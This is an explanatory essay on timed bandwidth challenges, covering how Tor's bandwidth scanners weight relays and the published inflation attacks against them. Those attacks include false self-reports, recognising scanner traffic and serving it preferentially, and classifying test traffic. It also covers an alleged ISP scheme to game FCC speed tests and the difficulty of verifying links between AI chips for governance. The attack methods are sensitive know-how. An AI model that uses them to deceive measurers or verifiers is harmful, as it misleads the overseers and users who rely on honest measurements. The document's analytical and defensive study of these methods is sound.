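# Timed bandwidth challenges between AI chips and what Tor relay measurement teaches about them

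## Tor relays, chip links and the problem of proving capacity

A timed bandwidth challenge tests how fast a communication link can carry data. One party, the verifier, asks another, the prover, to move a known amount of data before a deadline. If the data arrives in time, the verifier has evidence that the link can run at least that fast. An internet speed test works in much the same way, but a timed challenge is meant for provers who might gain from a false result.

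Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, has dealt with servers that overstate their capacity for over fifteen years. It sends more traffic to faster servers, called relays, which gives some operators who want more traffic a reason to exaggerate their relays' speed. A similar problem now arises with AI accelerators, the chips (mostly data-center GPUs) that train and run large AI models. Training a large model takes many accelerators with very fast links between them, and AI governance researchers have begun to ask how an outsider could check which chips share such links. One company often owns both chips and the wire between them, which gives it ways to cheat that a Tor relay lacks.

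### How Tor spreads traffic over its relays

Tor hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through relays, volunteer-run servers that forward other people's encrypted data. *Browse All Relays*, a page on the monitoring site 1aeo.com, listed 10,735 of them on 6 August 2026. A user's Tor software, the client, normally builds a path through three relays, called a circuit. The client agrees on a separate key with each relay, which uses it to remove one layer of encryption from outgoing data or add one to replies. Only the first relay, the guard, sees the user's network address, and only the last, the exit, sees the destination.

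Clients choose the exit first, then the guard, then the middle relay, under the rules in the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*. Each choice is a weighted lottery. Every relay has a number, its consensus weight, and the chance that a client picks relay *r* is roughly

P(*r*) = weight of *r* ÷ total weight of all relays,

with corrections for the position in the circuit, since only some relays can serve as guards or exits. A client also never puts two relays of one declared family (relays whose operator has listed them as belonging together) into the same circuit.

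The directory authorities, currently nine trusted servers, set the weights in an hourly vote. The Tor software ships with a default list of these servers, according to the Tor Project's *Outline* of the directory system. The authorities exchange votes, then compute and sign a document called the consensus, which every client uses. Most of the nine include figures from a bandwidth authority, a service that combines relays' own reports with download tests. When at least three votes contain a measurement of a relay, its weight is the median of those measurements, according to the Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes*. A relay that fools one bandwidth authority can therefore move its weight only as far as the next measurement in the ranked list.

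An operator who runs both the guard and the exit of a circuit can match the timing and volume of traffic at the two ends, and so connect a user to the site they visit. More consensus weight brings more circuits through the operator's relays, so the operator can expose more users.

An attacker's gain from inflating its relays' weight grows faster than the weight itself. If clients drew guard and exit independently for every circuit, an operator with 5% of the weight in each position would hold both ends of 0.25% of circuits. If the operator doubled that weight by cheating, an inflation factor of 2, the figure would rise to about 0.9%. Real clients keep the same guard for long stretches, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why modest exaggeration is worth an attacker's effort. For scale, nothingtohide.nl's *Families by bandwidth* listed one family of 348 relays with 6.74% of all consensus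 weight on 15 October 2026. That operator had declared the family, so clients avoid using more than one of its relays in the same circuit, but an attacker would omit the declaration.

### What a measured rate can prove

*FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020), which proposes a more secure speed test for Tor, distinguishes throughput from capacity. Throughput is the traffic that a system actually forwarded per second over a stated period. Capacity is the highest throughput it can handle. A relay with few users has low throughput even if its capacity is high.

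A Tor relay can have several very different bandwidth figures, none of which is its capacity. On 4 November 2026, the 1aeo.com page *View Relay "HoustonTexas4TorCom"* listed the relay's observed bandwidth as 55 Mbit/s, which is its own report of the highest throughput it sustained for any 10 seconds in the last 5 days. The operator had set a rate limit of 839 Mbit/s and a burst limit of 1.05 Gbit/s. Five of the seven bandwidth authorities had measured the relay at 40 to 120 Mbit/s, and the median of 76.8 became its weight. If the relay's own report is true, its capacity is at least 55 Mbit/s and could be many times that.

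The two limits reflect another distinction. In the Tor Project's *Bandwidth values in Tor*, the average rate is what a relay will sustain over long periods and the burst rate is what it will carry for very short intervals. Any link with memory attached to it has a similar split. Suppose a link can carry *C* bits per second indefinitely, and a buffer at its near end can soak up *B* bits at once. In a test of *T* seconds the sender can push in up to *C* × *T* + *B* bits, so the link appears to run at

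apparent rate = *C* + *B* ÷ *T*.

If the true rate is 1 Gbit/s and the buffer holds one gigabit, a 0.1-second test gives 11 Gbit/s, while a 30-second test gives 1.03 Gbit/s. To measure sustained capacity, a verifier has to test for long enough that the buffer hardly affects the result.

Even a long test establishes only a lower bound on a link's capacity. If *D* bits actually crossed the link in *T* seconds, its capacity was at least *D* ÷ *T*. For example, a hundred gigabits in ten seconds means a capacity of at least 10 Gbit/s. A slow result does not establish an upper bound, because a prover can always transfer data more slowly than the link allows. The verifier would need some other reason to believe that the prover was going as fast as it could.

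Tor can mostly tolerate relays that hide part of their capacity, because those relays receive less traffic and attackers want theirs to look fast.

### The links between AI chips

Several kinds of verifier might want to know how accelerators connect to each other, and they do not all need the same bound on bandwidth. A customer who rents a group of chips needs a lower bound, to confirm that the links are as fast as the contract specifies. A regulator needs to know which chips took part in a training run, because a developer could report part of the run and conceal the rest, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. A lower bound can confirm that the declared chips share the declared links, but it cannot rule out links to undeclared chips, which are the regulator's main concern. An inspector under a treaty with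 an interconnect limit, which caps the data rate between groups of chips, would need an upper bound.

Chips use different physical links at different distances. Inside a server, NVIDIA GPUs exchange data over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection, usually through dedicated switch chips. A slower, general-purpose connection called PCIe links them to the server's main processor and network cards. *Backend Network Topologies for AI Fabrics* (2025) describes a server with eight H100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, in which each GPU has 900 GB/s of bandwidth over NVLink but 64 GB/s over PCIe (32 GB/s in each direction). In the newest systems, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack, across multiple servers.

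Data travels between servers through network cards and one or more layers of switches. Some designs give every GPU its own card, while cheaper ones make several GPUs share a 200 Gbit/s card. A shared card can look adequate until all its GPUs send at once, which is one reason a customer might want a test. Operators join servers into pods of, for example, 64 GPUs. The switches within a pod can carry all its GPUs' traffic at full speed, and a further layer of switches connects the pods.

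Traffic between sites runs over long-distance fibre that many chips share. The chips that train one model usually sit in a single data center or campus, but O'Gara and colleagues note that developers are strongly interested in training across several distant clusters. Training methods that need less communication would make slower links between sites more useful, and so make it harder to say where a cluster ends.

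Two chips can also have more than one route between them. If something blocks NVLink, data can still travel, more slowly, over PCIe to the main processor and then to the other chip. In some network layouts, even the normal route is indirect. A GPU copies data over NVLink to a neighbour in the same server, and the neighbour's network card sends it on. Whether two chips "share a fast link" therefore depends on the path between them, and the slowest part of that path sets its capacity.

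The table below compares current rates. The relay figure comes from nothingtohide.nl's *Explore Top 500 Relays*, which uses Tor Project data. The per-GPU figures come from NVIDIA's specification for Vera Rubin NVL72, its current rack-scale system. Manufacturers often add a link's two directions together, so the last column gives every rate for one direction, in bits (a byte is eight bits).

| Link | Published figure | What the figure counts | Rate in one direction |
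|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest Tor relay on 2 December 2026, by its own report (nothingtohide.nl) | 1.18 Gbit/s | One-way | 0.00118 Tbit/s |
| One fast data-center switch port (*Backend Network Topologies for AI Fabrics*) | 800 Gbit/s | One-way, with the same rate available in reverse | 0.8 Tbit/s |
| Network bandwidth per Rubin GPU (NVIDIA) | 0.45 TB/s | Two-way total | 1.8 Tbit/s |
| Sixth-generation NVLink, per Rubin GPU (NVIDIA) | 3 TB/s | Two-way total | 12 Tbit/s |

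NVIDIA's specification marks the network figure as two-way but leaves the NVLink figure unmarked, so reading the NVLink figure as two-way relies on other sources. AMAX's *Fifth Generation NVIDIA NVLink*, a server vendor's page, describes the previous generation's 1.8 TB/s as bidirectional, and 3DTested's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* describes the sixth generation's figure the same way. A verifier who took the NVLink figure as one-way would expect twice the rate that the chip can deliver in one direction.

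Specifications also change. NVIDIA earlier listed the sixth generation at 3.6 TB/s per GPU, but *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported in October that the company had quietly edited its specification sheet. An honest chip at the new rate needs 20% more time than a deadline based on the old rate allows. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*, expects a GPU with the seventh generation by 2028.

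One NVLink connection in the table is about ten thousand times as fast as the fastest relay. A ten-second test at the relay's rate transfers about 1.5 GB, which any laptop can hold in memory. The same test over NVLink would transfer 15 TB in one direction, enough to fill a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of memory in a fifth of a second. The chips in a sustained test would therefore have to produce, check and discard data as they went.

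### Who holds the ends of the path

In Tor, the measurer is one end of the path under test. The Tor Project's *How Bandwidth Scanners Monitor The Tor Network* describes how a scanner builds a path through the target relay and a second, faster relay, downloads data from a web server through both, and divides the amount of data by the time taken. The relay can try to cheat, but the bytes still have to reach the measurer's machine, which counts them and times them with a clock that the relay does not control.

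A verifier of chip links controls neither end of the link. Chip A reports that it sent a terabyte and chip B reports that it received one, but both chips belong to the prover. They are colluding ends, meaning that one party runs both and they can share secrets in advance. If the prover loads the same short seed for a random-number generator into both chips, chip B can compute the whole terabyte itself and answer any question about its contents, even without a fast link to chip A.

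The natural remedy is for the verifier to generate fresh random data for the test, which nobody could have stored, predicted or compressed. But the verifier must first load the data into chip A. Through an 800 Gbit/s port, loading one second's worth of NVLink traffic takes fifteen seconds, during which the prover can pass the data to chip B over the ordinary network.

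## How Tor combines self-reports with download tests

Tor bases a relay's weight on two numbers, the relay's own bandwidth report and the result of test downloads that Tor's scanners count and time themselves. Tor at first relied on the reports alone and later added the download tests to correct them, but an operator can still gain weight by falsifying a report.

Before version 0.2.1.17-rc of the Tor software, clients weighted each relay by its advertised bandwidth. Dingledine and Mathewson's *Tor Path Specification* defines this as the smaller of the relay's rate limit and its observed bandwidth. The operator sets the rate limit and can modify the relay software that calculates the observed bandwidth. The only safeguard was that clients treated any figure above 10 MB/s (80 Mbit/s) as 10 MB/s. The owner of a relay on a slow home connection could still claim 80 Mbit/s, and the relay would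 attract as much traffic as one that truthfully reported 800 Mbit/s.

### How TorFlow turned downloads into weights

TorFlow, Tor's first bandwidth scanner, compared relays by downloading files through them. *Bandwidth Scanner specification* (Loesing, Perry and Gibson, 2011) describes the procedure. Each bandwidth authority ran four scanning processes in parallel, each covering a different speed band of relays. Each process tested its band in slices of 50 relays that had performed similarly in earlier tests.

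For each test, the scanner picked two relays from the slice, starting with those it had tested least, and built a circuit through them. The second relay had to allow exit traffic. The scanner then downloaded a file from the bandwidth authority's own web server and divided the bytes received by the time between opening and closing the connection. File sizes ranged from 8 MB for the fastest relays to 128 kB for the slowest. The scanner stayed with a slice until it had selected every relay at least five times and completed about 82 downloads, 65% of the 125 that five tests per relay would require.

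A download through two relays can go no faster than the slower relay, so a slow download may be due to a relay's partner. TorFlow therefore calculated both the mean speed of all of a relay's downloads and a filtered mean, which left out every download slower than the first mean. If a relay's five downloads ran at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 Mbit/s, its mean would be 6 Mbit/s and its filtered mean, taken over the last three, would be 8 Mbit/s.

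Once an hour, TorFlow compared these figures with the same averages for the whole network. The Tor Project's *Torflow aggregation and scaling*, which reconstructs the calculation from the program's code, gives the result as

weight = advertised bandwidth × speed ratio,

where the speed ratio is the larger of

relay's mean ÷ network's mean, and relay's filtered mean ÷ network's filtered mean.

A relay whose downloads run at the average speed gets a weight equal to its advertised bandwidth, and a relay whose downloads run twice as fast gets double its advertised bandwidth.

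The download test could also be cheated. Loesing and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner did not check the web server's certificate or whether the download was a sensible length. A dishonest exit operator could therefore have made the relay answer in the server's place with invented data, and the scanner would have counted those bytes as downloaded.

### What sbws changed

In 2018 the Tor Project began work on the Simple Bandwidth Scanner, or sbws, to replace TorFlow. TorFlow depended on libraries that nobody maintained anymore, and a relay could get stuck in a slow slice, because the scanner then tested it only with slow partners and its results tended to stay low. The Tor Project's 2019 post on the scanners explains that sbws has no slices.

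The Tor Project's *How sbws works* describes the new procedure. The scanner first measures relays it has never measured, then those with the oldest results. It pairs each target, the relay being measured, with another relay in a circuit. It picks this partner at random from relays with double the target's consensus weight, and lowers that requirement if it finds none. A faster partner makes the target more likely to limit the download speed. However, consensus weight depends on self-reports, so the scanner may pair an honest target with a slow relay whose operator has inflated its weight.

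The scanner then requests a randomly placed 16 MiB stretch of a large file. If the download takes less than 5 seconds or more than 10, the scanner discards the result and requests a longer stretch if the download was too quick, or a shorter one if it was too slow. It normally continues until it has five downloads within that range. TorFlow's fixed file sizes could give a fast relay a very short test, in which start-up delays and buffers have more effect on the result.

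Each download uses a single stream, and a stream in the original Tor program can carry only about 11 MB/s, or 88 Mbit/s. The fastest relay in December 2026 reported more than 13 times that rate. Test downloads through a 100 Mbit/s relay and a 1 Gbit/s relay may therefore run at the same speed if both have capacity to spare, in which case only the self-reports show which relay is faster.

The new scanner kept TorFlow's formula, and the speed ratio is easy to calculate from public data. On 5 November 2026, 1AEO's *View Relay "TORKeFFORG25"* (2026) listed a relay with an observed bandwidth of 433 Mbit/s, a much higher rate limit and a consensus weight of 680 Mbit/s. Dividing the weight by the self-reported observed bandwidth gives a speed ratio of about 1.6.

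### How a false report raises a relay's weight

The formula multiplies the report by the speed ratio, so a large enough false report can outweigh a poor test result. Suppose test downloads across the network average 20 Mbit/s. A slow relay can carry 10 Mbit/s in total, and its test downloads run at 4 Mbit/s, a fifth of the average. The table compares its weight under a true report and a false one with the weight of an honest relay that has 20 times its capacity.

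| Relay | Real capacity (Mbit/s) | Reported (Mbit/s) | Test speed (Mbit/s) | Speed ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow relay, true report | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Slow relay, false report | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Fast relay, true report | 200 | 200 | 20 | 1 | 200 |

The false report gives the slow relay an inflation factor of 100 and the same weight as the fast one. Taking the median of several bandwidth authorities' votes does not help, because they all multiply their speed ratios by the same report, so a false report raises every vote.

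The gain shrinks as clients arrive. If the relay divides its capacity equally among its connections, and the number of connections grows in proportion to its weight, each connection slows down as the weight rises. In this example the weight settles at 20. The relay then has ten times as many connections as it had at a weight of 2, its test downloads run at 0.4 Mbit/s, and the formula gives 1,000 × 0.4 ÷ 20 = 20. Under these assumptions, the lasting inflation factor is the square root of the exaggeration, so overstating bandwidth a hundredfold still raises the relay's weight tenfold. A relay that recognises test traffic and serves it ahead of its clients' traffic can avoid this reduction in its gain.

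TorFlow also capped each relay's weight at 5% of the sum of all relays' new weights. This cap was far above most relays' weights. Jansen and Johnson, in *On the Accuracy of Tor Bandwidth Estimation*, estimated that the 4,867 relays they tested in August 2019 had a combined capacity of about 550 Gbit/s and a median capacity of 53.6 Mbit/s. If weights had matched those capacities, the cap would have been 27.5 Gbit/s, about 500 times the median relay's weight. The cap also applied to each relay separately, so an operator with ten relays at the limit would have held half of all the weight.

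In a discussion of the new scanner's design, teor (2018, *Bandwidth scanner*) suggested lowering the cap to 1%, since the largest relay then held only 0.5%. Mike Perry, TorFlow's main developer, thought this reasonable, but the team kept 5% to match TorFlow. A 1% cap would still have let the median relay inflate its weight about a hundredfold. A cap low enough to stop a small relay from cheating would also take traffic away from honest large ones, because the same cap applies to every relay, whatever its real capacity.

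### The dispute over self-reports

In December 2015, Rob Jansen filed ticket 17810 in Tor's bug tracker, *TorFlow should ignore self-reported bandwidths when measuring relays* (robgjansen, 2015). Jansen pointed out that a high self-report gives a relay an inflated weight, whether or not the operator intends it.

Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, replied as arma (2015) and proposed a stopgap. Bandwidth authorities could refuse to raise any relay's weight by more than some multiple at a time, giving people a chance to notice something odd. If the limit were a doubling per update, a hundredfold increase would take seven updates. This would delay the attack without preventing it, and honest new relays would also gain weight more slowly.

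In April 2018, teor (2018) wrote in the still-open ticket that a test download measures roughly the relay's unused bandwidth or its bandwidth divided by the number of connections it is serving, whichever is larger. Neither quantity is the relay's capacity. A 1 Gbit/s relay with 500 busy connections can give each one 2 Mbit/s, and so can a 10 Mbit/s relay with five. A scanner that ignored self-reports would measure the same speed at both and assign them the same weight, which would overload the small relay and leave most of the large one idle.

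Perry made a similar argument in the 2018 discussion, describing TorFlow's goal as every relay having the same spare capacity for one additional client connection. The download tests show whether a relay has more or less spare capacity than the others, and the relay's self-report gives its size. Perry wrote that a scanner could use raw measurements as weights only if it measured each relay's total throughput in some way, as PeerFlow had done using relays' reports about each other.

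Perry had also tried using continuous feedback to adjust the weights until test speeds evened out. The faster relays ran out of processor time, memory or network connections before they reached the target, and Tor gave too little error information to show which limit they had hit. Perry left the feedback code in place with settings that made it equivalent to the simple formula.

The developers of sbws tried to do without self-reports. They planned to multiply all measured speeds by one factor, chosen so that each bandwidth authority's weights would add up to a similar total. The Tor Project's *Scaling bandwidths* still describes this linear method, but in November 2018 teor reported that it had not worked and that sbws had returned to TorFlow's formula. Compatibility was another reason to use that formula, since the two scanners had to run side by side during the changeover. The Tor Project's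 *Use torflow scaling/aggregation option as the default* gives the aim as replacing TorFlow without major changes to the bandwidth files. Perry wanted to alternate the scanners weekly and compare Tor's performance, but the team had too few people and servers.

For a time, sbws had a rule with an effect like that of Dingledine's stopgap. It multiplied the speed ratio by the smaller of the relay's advertised bandwidth and its current consensus weight. Under that rule, the slow relay in the table would have gained nothing from its false report, because the scanner would have applied the ratio of 0.2 to the relay's existing weight of 2. The developers removed the rule in version 1.3.0, in August 2021. According to the Tor Project's *Changelog* (2025) for sbws, it had prevented new and returning relays from growing.

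### Errors without any cheating

Even an honest report can be far too low, because it reflects only the traffic a relay has carried. A 1 Gbit/s relay that has carried at most 50 Mbit/s in recent days will report 50 Mbit/s. Its weight then stays low, so few clients choose it and it has little chance to record a higher figure.

New relays start with a low reported bandwidth. Jansen and Johnson explain that a relay tests itself at startup by sending 125 KiB over each of four circuits. If this finishes within 10 seconds, the relay reports 50 KiB/s, or about 0.4 Mbit/s. Scanner downloads then help raise this figure. In 2018 teor estimated that sbws began testing at the median relay's bandwidth and could double it every five days. At that pace, a 1 Gbit/s relay that starts at 50 Mbit/s needs about three weeks to reach its full capacity in these tests.

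Traudt, Jansen and Johnson estimated the size of these errors from Tor's public archives for August 2008 to July 2019. They had no independent record of what each relay could carry, so they used its highest advertised bandwidth over a preceding period as a stand-in for its true capacity. The error at any moment was then

capacity error = 1 − advertised bandwidth ÷ highest advertised bandwidth in the period.

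With a one-year period, the median relay had an average error of 28%, and a quarter of relays had an average error of 49% or more. With a one-day period, the median fell to 7%. In the median hour, the relays' reports added up to 36% less than the one-year estimate of the network's capacity, and in the worst hour to 60% less. The one-year figures may count some real changes as errors, for example when an operator moves a relay to a slower connection. But a relay that never received enough traffic to fill its capacity would show little error, however large that capacity was.

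In the same analysis, Traudt and colleagues measured how far Tor's weights were from matching relay capacity. They took each relay's share of the total weight and its share of the total capacity, added up the absolute differences, and halved the sum. The result is the proportion of weight that would have to move to make the shares match. For example, if two equally fast relays had 70% and 30% of the weight, the result would be 20%. In the 2019 data, Tor's weights were off by 15 to 25%. Over the whole period, more than 85% of relays had less weight than their estimated capacity warranted, while a small minority had too much.

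On 6 August 2019, Jansen and Johnson began an experiment on the live network to test whether idle relays were the cause. They used one machine with a 1 Gbit/s connection to build ten circuits through each relay in turn and send data through all ten as fast as possible for 20 seconds. The relays ran their normal software, so they included this traffic in their next reports. After 51 hours, the researchers had tested 4,867 relays, and another 2,132 had not responded in time.

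Tor's estimated capacity rose by about 200 Gbit/s. The total for the tested relays went from 360 to 550 Gbit/s, an increase of roughly 50%. Even the new total is a lower bound, because the test could not push any relay beyond 1 Gbit/s. The increase faded over the following days, as the test traffic dropped out of the relays' five-day records.

Most of the hidden capacity was in large relays. In the fastest quarter of relays, the median relay had failed to report 32.5% of the capacity it showed after the test, compared with 0% in the slowest quarter. The quarter of relays with the most hidden capacity had a median uptime of 57% over the previous year, compared with 93% for the quarter with the least. Relays that are often offline have less time to attract the traffic that would raise their self-reported capacity.

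These unintentional errors also help attackers. Because Tor tends to give large relays too little weight, an operator who spreads the same bandwidth over many small, long-running relays gets a larger share of clients. Jansen and Johnson add that anyone could repeat their speed test on selected relays to raise those relays' weights. An internet provider, for example, could steer more users towards relays on networks it can watch, without running any relays itself. The relays' higher self-reports would be accurate, because the relays would have carried the test traffic.

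### The scanners in 2026

Seven of the nine directory authorities counted as bandwidth authorities on 2 December 2026, according to Nothing to Hide's *View Relay "artikel5ev4"* (2026), up from six on 29 March in 1AEO's *View Relay "delay"* (2026). On 13 March, an automatic notice from the Tor Project (2026) warned that the authority longclaw was reporting no scanner results, but longclaw was back among the seven by November. Since Tor needs only three measurements to take a median, it can lose several scanners and still measure most relays.

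The authorities can disagree widely about a single relay. For the relay "delay", the highest of the five measurements in March was about eight times the lowest. The authorities all multiply by the relay's own report, so most of that spread probably came from the download tests, which depend on the partner relay, the scanner's location and the traffic at the time.

By February 2022, most bandwidth authorities were running sbws. That month, Koppen (2022), in *onbasca*, announced a successor that stores its results in a database and should be easier to test and extend. But work on sbws continued, and version 2.2.0 came out in October 2025.

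Recent versions of sbws changed how it tests relays. Since version 1.6.0, in 2023, it can upload data instead of downloading it when the directory authorities turn on a network-wide setting. The sender controls the pace of a transfer, so with uploads the scanner's own Tor client can detect when the slow start-up phase has ended. Since version 2.1.0, in 2024, sbws has tested every relay as the first in the circuit, followed by an exit relay. Version 2.2.0 fills uploads with random data instead of zeros and can adjust the size of each upload to the speed of the previous one, though this adjustment is off by default.

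The formula has stayed the same, and the README of the Tor Project's *sbws* repository still gives TorFlow's scaling as the method for calculating weights. But version 2.0.0, also from 2024, takes each relay's figures from its latest available report instead of the one stored with the test result, so a new report, true or false, can take effect sooner.

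## Why a relay can recognise a test and treat it differently

Test downloads correct a relay's false report of its own bandwidth only if the relay treats the scanner as it treats its users. An operator can modify the relay's software to recognise the scanner's traffic, give it the whole link, and slow down or refuse everyone else. The scanner then correctly measures a speed that no user gets.

### What gives a test away

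Encryption hides the contents of the data that a relay forwards, but the relay still needs the addresses of the machine that sent each packet and the machine that should get it next. Those addresses are usually enough to identify a test. The bandwidth authorities' network addresses are public, as Sendner, Stang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MirageFlow*, a paper on inflation attacks. A relay can therefore recognise a scanner from its first packet, and there are only a handful of authorities to look for.

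The short test circuit exposes those addresses because it has no middle relay, the only position that connects directly to neither end. The first relay receives traffic directly from the scanner, and the second connects directly to the web server that holds the test file. TorFlow always fetched that file from the same address. The newer scanner, sbws, puts the relay under test first, which exposes the scanner's address to that relay.

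A circuit of fewer than three relays is also a clue that traffic is a test, since ordinary clients use at least three. Sendner and colleagues consider circuit length alone enough to tell tests from user traffic.

### What an operator gains

An attacker who wants to identify Tor users needs to carry their circuits but not much of their data. Johnson, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *PeerFlow*, note that an attacker can try to match the two ends of a connection before the user's application has sent anything, and then halt the flow immediately. A relay that does this uses almost no bandwidth on users. If it also serves the scanner at full speed, it keeps attracting new users.

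Thill showed that relays could recognise TorFlow's tests and treat them differently. Johnson and colleagues later measured how much a relay could gain by doing this, using a simulated Tor network with 498 relays, 7,500 clients, four directory authorities and one bandwidth authority running TorFlow. One exit relay with a 300 Mbit/s link behaved honestly in three runs. In six others, it forwarded only test traffic and reported a bandwidth of 125,000 KB/s (1 Gbit/s), over three times the speed of its link.

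| | Honest runs | Attack runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median throughput (MiB/s) | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Median share of consensus weight | 7% | 11% |
| Percentage points of weight per MiB/s carried | 0.311 | 55 |

The inflation factor compares the last row's two figures:

(11 ÷ 0.2) ÷ (7 ÷ 22.5) = 55 ÷ 0.311 ≈ 177.

Most of this inflation factor comes from the drop in the relay's traffic. Its throughput fell to less than a hundredth of the honest level, while its weight rose by a factor of only 1.6. The rise in weight is the less certain result, since the attack runs had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even if the weight had stayed at 7%, the inflation factor would still have been about 112. The figure of 177 depends on rounding, because a throughput reported as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which gives factors from about 236 down to 141.

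Johnson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with 1% of the network's bandwidth could attract 64% of client connections. This follows from multiplying the attacker's share by 177 and leaving the other 99% unchanged:

177 ÷ (177 + 99) ≈ 64%.

However, the simulated relay kept its 300 Mbit/s link throughout and needed it to do well in the tests. The 1% is therefore a share of the traffic carried, and the attacker's links would have to be much faster than carrying that share requires. An operator who pays by the gigabyte gets the full benefit of the attack, but one who pays for link speed gets only the 1.6-fold rise in weight, unless several relays share a link. Both weights in the simulation also exceed TorFlow's 5% cap on a single relay, so an attacker on the real network would have needed several relays to get as much weight.

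Refusing all users all the time is also conspicuous, but a relay can instead turn users away only while a test is running. In *TorMult*, the 2023 preprint of *MirageFlow*, Sendner and colleagues estimate the median test duration at 39 seconds, based on three months of Tor's published measurement files. Even if every scanner tested a relay daily, the relay would have to refuse users for only a few minutes a day.

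Even this milder version stops the weight of a relay that overstates its capacity from falling as clients arrive. The slow relay in the earlier example could carry 10 Mbit/s but reported 1,000. Its weight settled at 20 when it treated all connections alike. If it gives the scanner its whole link, the test always runs at 10 Mbit/s, half the network average of 20 Mbit/s. Its weight is then 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 however many clients it has, which is 250 times what it would be if the relay reported its true capacity and treated all connections alike.

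### Hiding the test in a three-relay circuit

An obvious remedy is to make tests look like user traffic. Greubel and colleagues proposed this as part of SmarTor, which puts the relay under test in the middle of a three-relay circuit, between a randomly chosen guard and exit. The relay connects only to two other relays, as it would with a real user, so it can't use a list of scanner addresses to recognise the test. SmarTor also replaces Tor's directory authorities with a program on a blockchain and many untrusted measurers. According to its abstract in the programme of the computer security conference ACSAC, its measurements are more reliable and precise than those of Tor's existing system.

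The remedy increases the load that tests put on the network by half, because every test byte has to cross three relays instead of two. It also works poorly for some relays. Johnson and colleagues point out that clients rarely choose certain guards and exits as middle relays, so a burst of traffic through one of them in that position would look suspicious. A scanner could test such a relay in its usual position, but there the relay would see either the source of the traffic or its destination.

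Sendner and colleagues examined whether a relay could recognise a test from its traffic even when the addresses did not reveal it. They ran their own relay on the live Tor network and built a scanner that placed that relay in the middle of three-relay circuits. The scanner downloaded files of 16, 20, 50 and 100 MB from three servers, producing about 3.4 GB of test traffic. The relay also captured 118 GB of user traffic. The researchers recorded only packet headers and arrival times, and from the middle position they could not see who the users were or which services they visited.

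They then masked addresses, port numbers and some other header fields, and trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of traffic. A neural network labelled each packet, and a second model combined the labels of five consecutive packets into one decision. Their measure was F1, which is high only when the classifier catches most tests and most of its alarms are correct. The neural network alone scored 67% on test traffic. With the second model, the score was above 99% for both test and user traffic.

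Sendner and colleagues report that a decision takes under 0.5 ms of computing time. They list the neural network's share as 0.35 ms per packet, so five packets may take closer to 2 ms. Either time is negligible in a test that lasts at least 25 seconds, and the relay can give the scanner full speed for the rest of the test.

These scores may not hold for other tests, because all the test traffic came from one scanner and passed through one relay, and the classifier may have learned features specific to that set-up. A large user download is probably the hardest traffic to tell from a test, and the data may have contained few of them. The recorded user flows averaged about eight packets, against more than 500 for the test flows, and the paper gives no separate score for large user downloads.

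Tests are also much rarer on a real relay than in the training data, where they made up about half the packets. If one flow in a thousand were a test and the classifier mislabelled 1% of user flows, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real test. That rate would make many detection systems useless, but an attacker can tolerate it because a false alarm only means giving some user good service for a while.

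Sendner and colleagues conclude that three-relay circuits cannot be an effective defence, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that a relay can probably recognise a scanner that makes sbws-style downloads through three relays. A scanner that imitated ordinary browsing might escape notice, but browsing puts little load on a relay, so the closer the imitation, the less the measurements would reveal about the relay's capacity. The researchers see more promise in methods that send no test traffic and estimate bandwidth from users' own traffic.

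### A broadband provider accused of favouring test homes

Internet providers face a similar temptation when a regulator measures their speeds. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) measures broadband speeds with devices in volunteers' homes and publishes a yearly comparison with the advertised speeds. On 1 February 2017, New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, sued Charter Communications and its subsidiary Spectrum, formerly Time Warner Cable, for promising customers speeds they knew they could not deliver. The complaint also accused Time Warner Cable of manipulating the FCC's tests.

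MacSurfer's *Lipstick on a pig*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, describes the accusation against Time Warner Cable. In 2013, the company assured the FCC that it would replace outdated modems for all its subscribers, starting with those in the test panel, and the FCC left the poor results out of its report. According to the complaint, the company replaced the panel's modems and told staff to give those homes "VIP treatment", while selling faster plans to other customers without checking that their modems could handle them.

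The complaint also quoted internal emails. In June 2013, the company's head of strategy suggested adding connections to Cogent, a network that carried Netflix traffic, during the month when the FCC collected its results. "We just have to make it work temporarily," the executive wrote. A year later, the same executive recommended setting modems about 20% above the advertised speed to push the FCC scores over 100%. This works because the scores are averages, so a home on a 100 Mbit/s plan that gets 120 at quiet times and 80 at busy ones can average 100, even though it falls short whenever the network is busy.

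Charter replied that the advertisements predated its purchase of Time Warner Cable and that it was upgrading the network. In court it argued that it had promised speeds only "up to" a maximum. It also cited the FCC's reports, which used results from the programme that its subsidiary was accused of gaming. Charter said these reports had regularly shown actual speeds at or above those advertised, according to the ruling *People v Charter Communications, Inc* (Sherwood, 2018).

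Sherwood, the trial judge, refused to dismiss the case in February 2018, and an appeals court unanimously upheld that decision, according to the New York Courts. Neither ruling established that the company had rigged the tests, because at that stage a judge assumes the complaint's facts are true. Charter then settled for $174 million, including $62.5 million in refunds to more than 700,000 subscribers, according to WXXI News' *NYS announces record consumer fraud settlement with Charter/Spectrum over internet service*. The settlement also required Charter to back up its speed claims with regular tests, according to Next TV's *Charter to Fork Over $174.2M in New York AG Settlement*.

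If the accusations were true, the company did not need a classifier to recognise tests, because it knew which homes had measuring devices and which month counted. It could improve the service in those homes during that month.

### Why a chip test cannot be secret

The owner of two AI chips would know even more about a test than Time Warner Cable did. A Tor scanner can at least try to make its tests look like user traffic, because anyone can send traffic through a relay. An outsider needs the owner's help to send data from one chip to another. The owner has to run the verifier's program on both chips, and either pause the chips' other work or let the test compete with it. The verifier can start the test at a random time, as in some proposals for Tor, but the owner will still know about the test once it begins.

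If the verifier only wants to show that a link can reach a certain speed, it does no harm for the owner to recognise the test. Pausing all other jobs helps the test run at full speed, and any data that actually crosses the link still counts towards a lower bound on its capacity.

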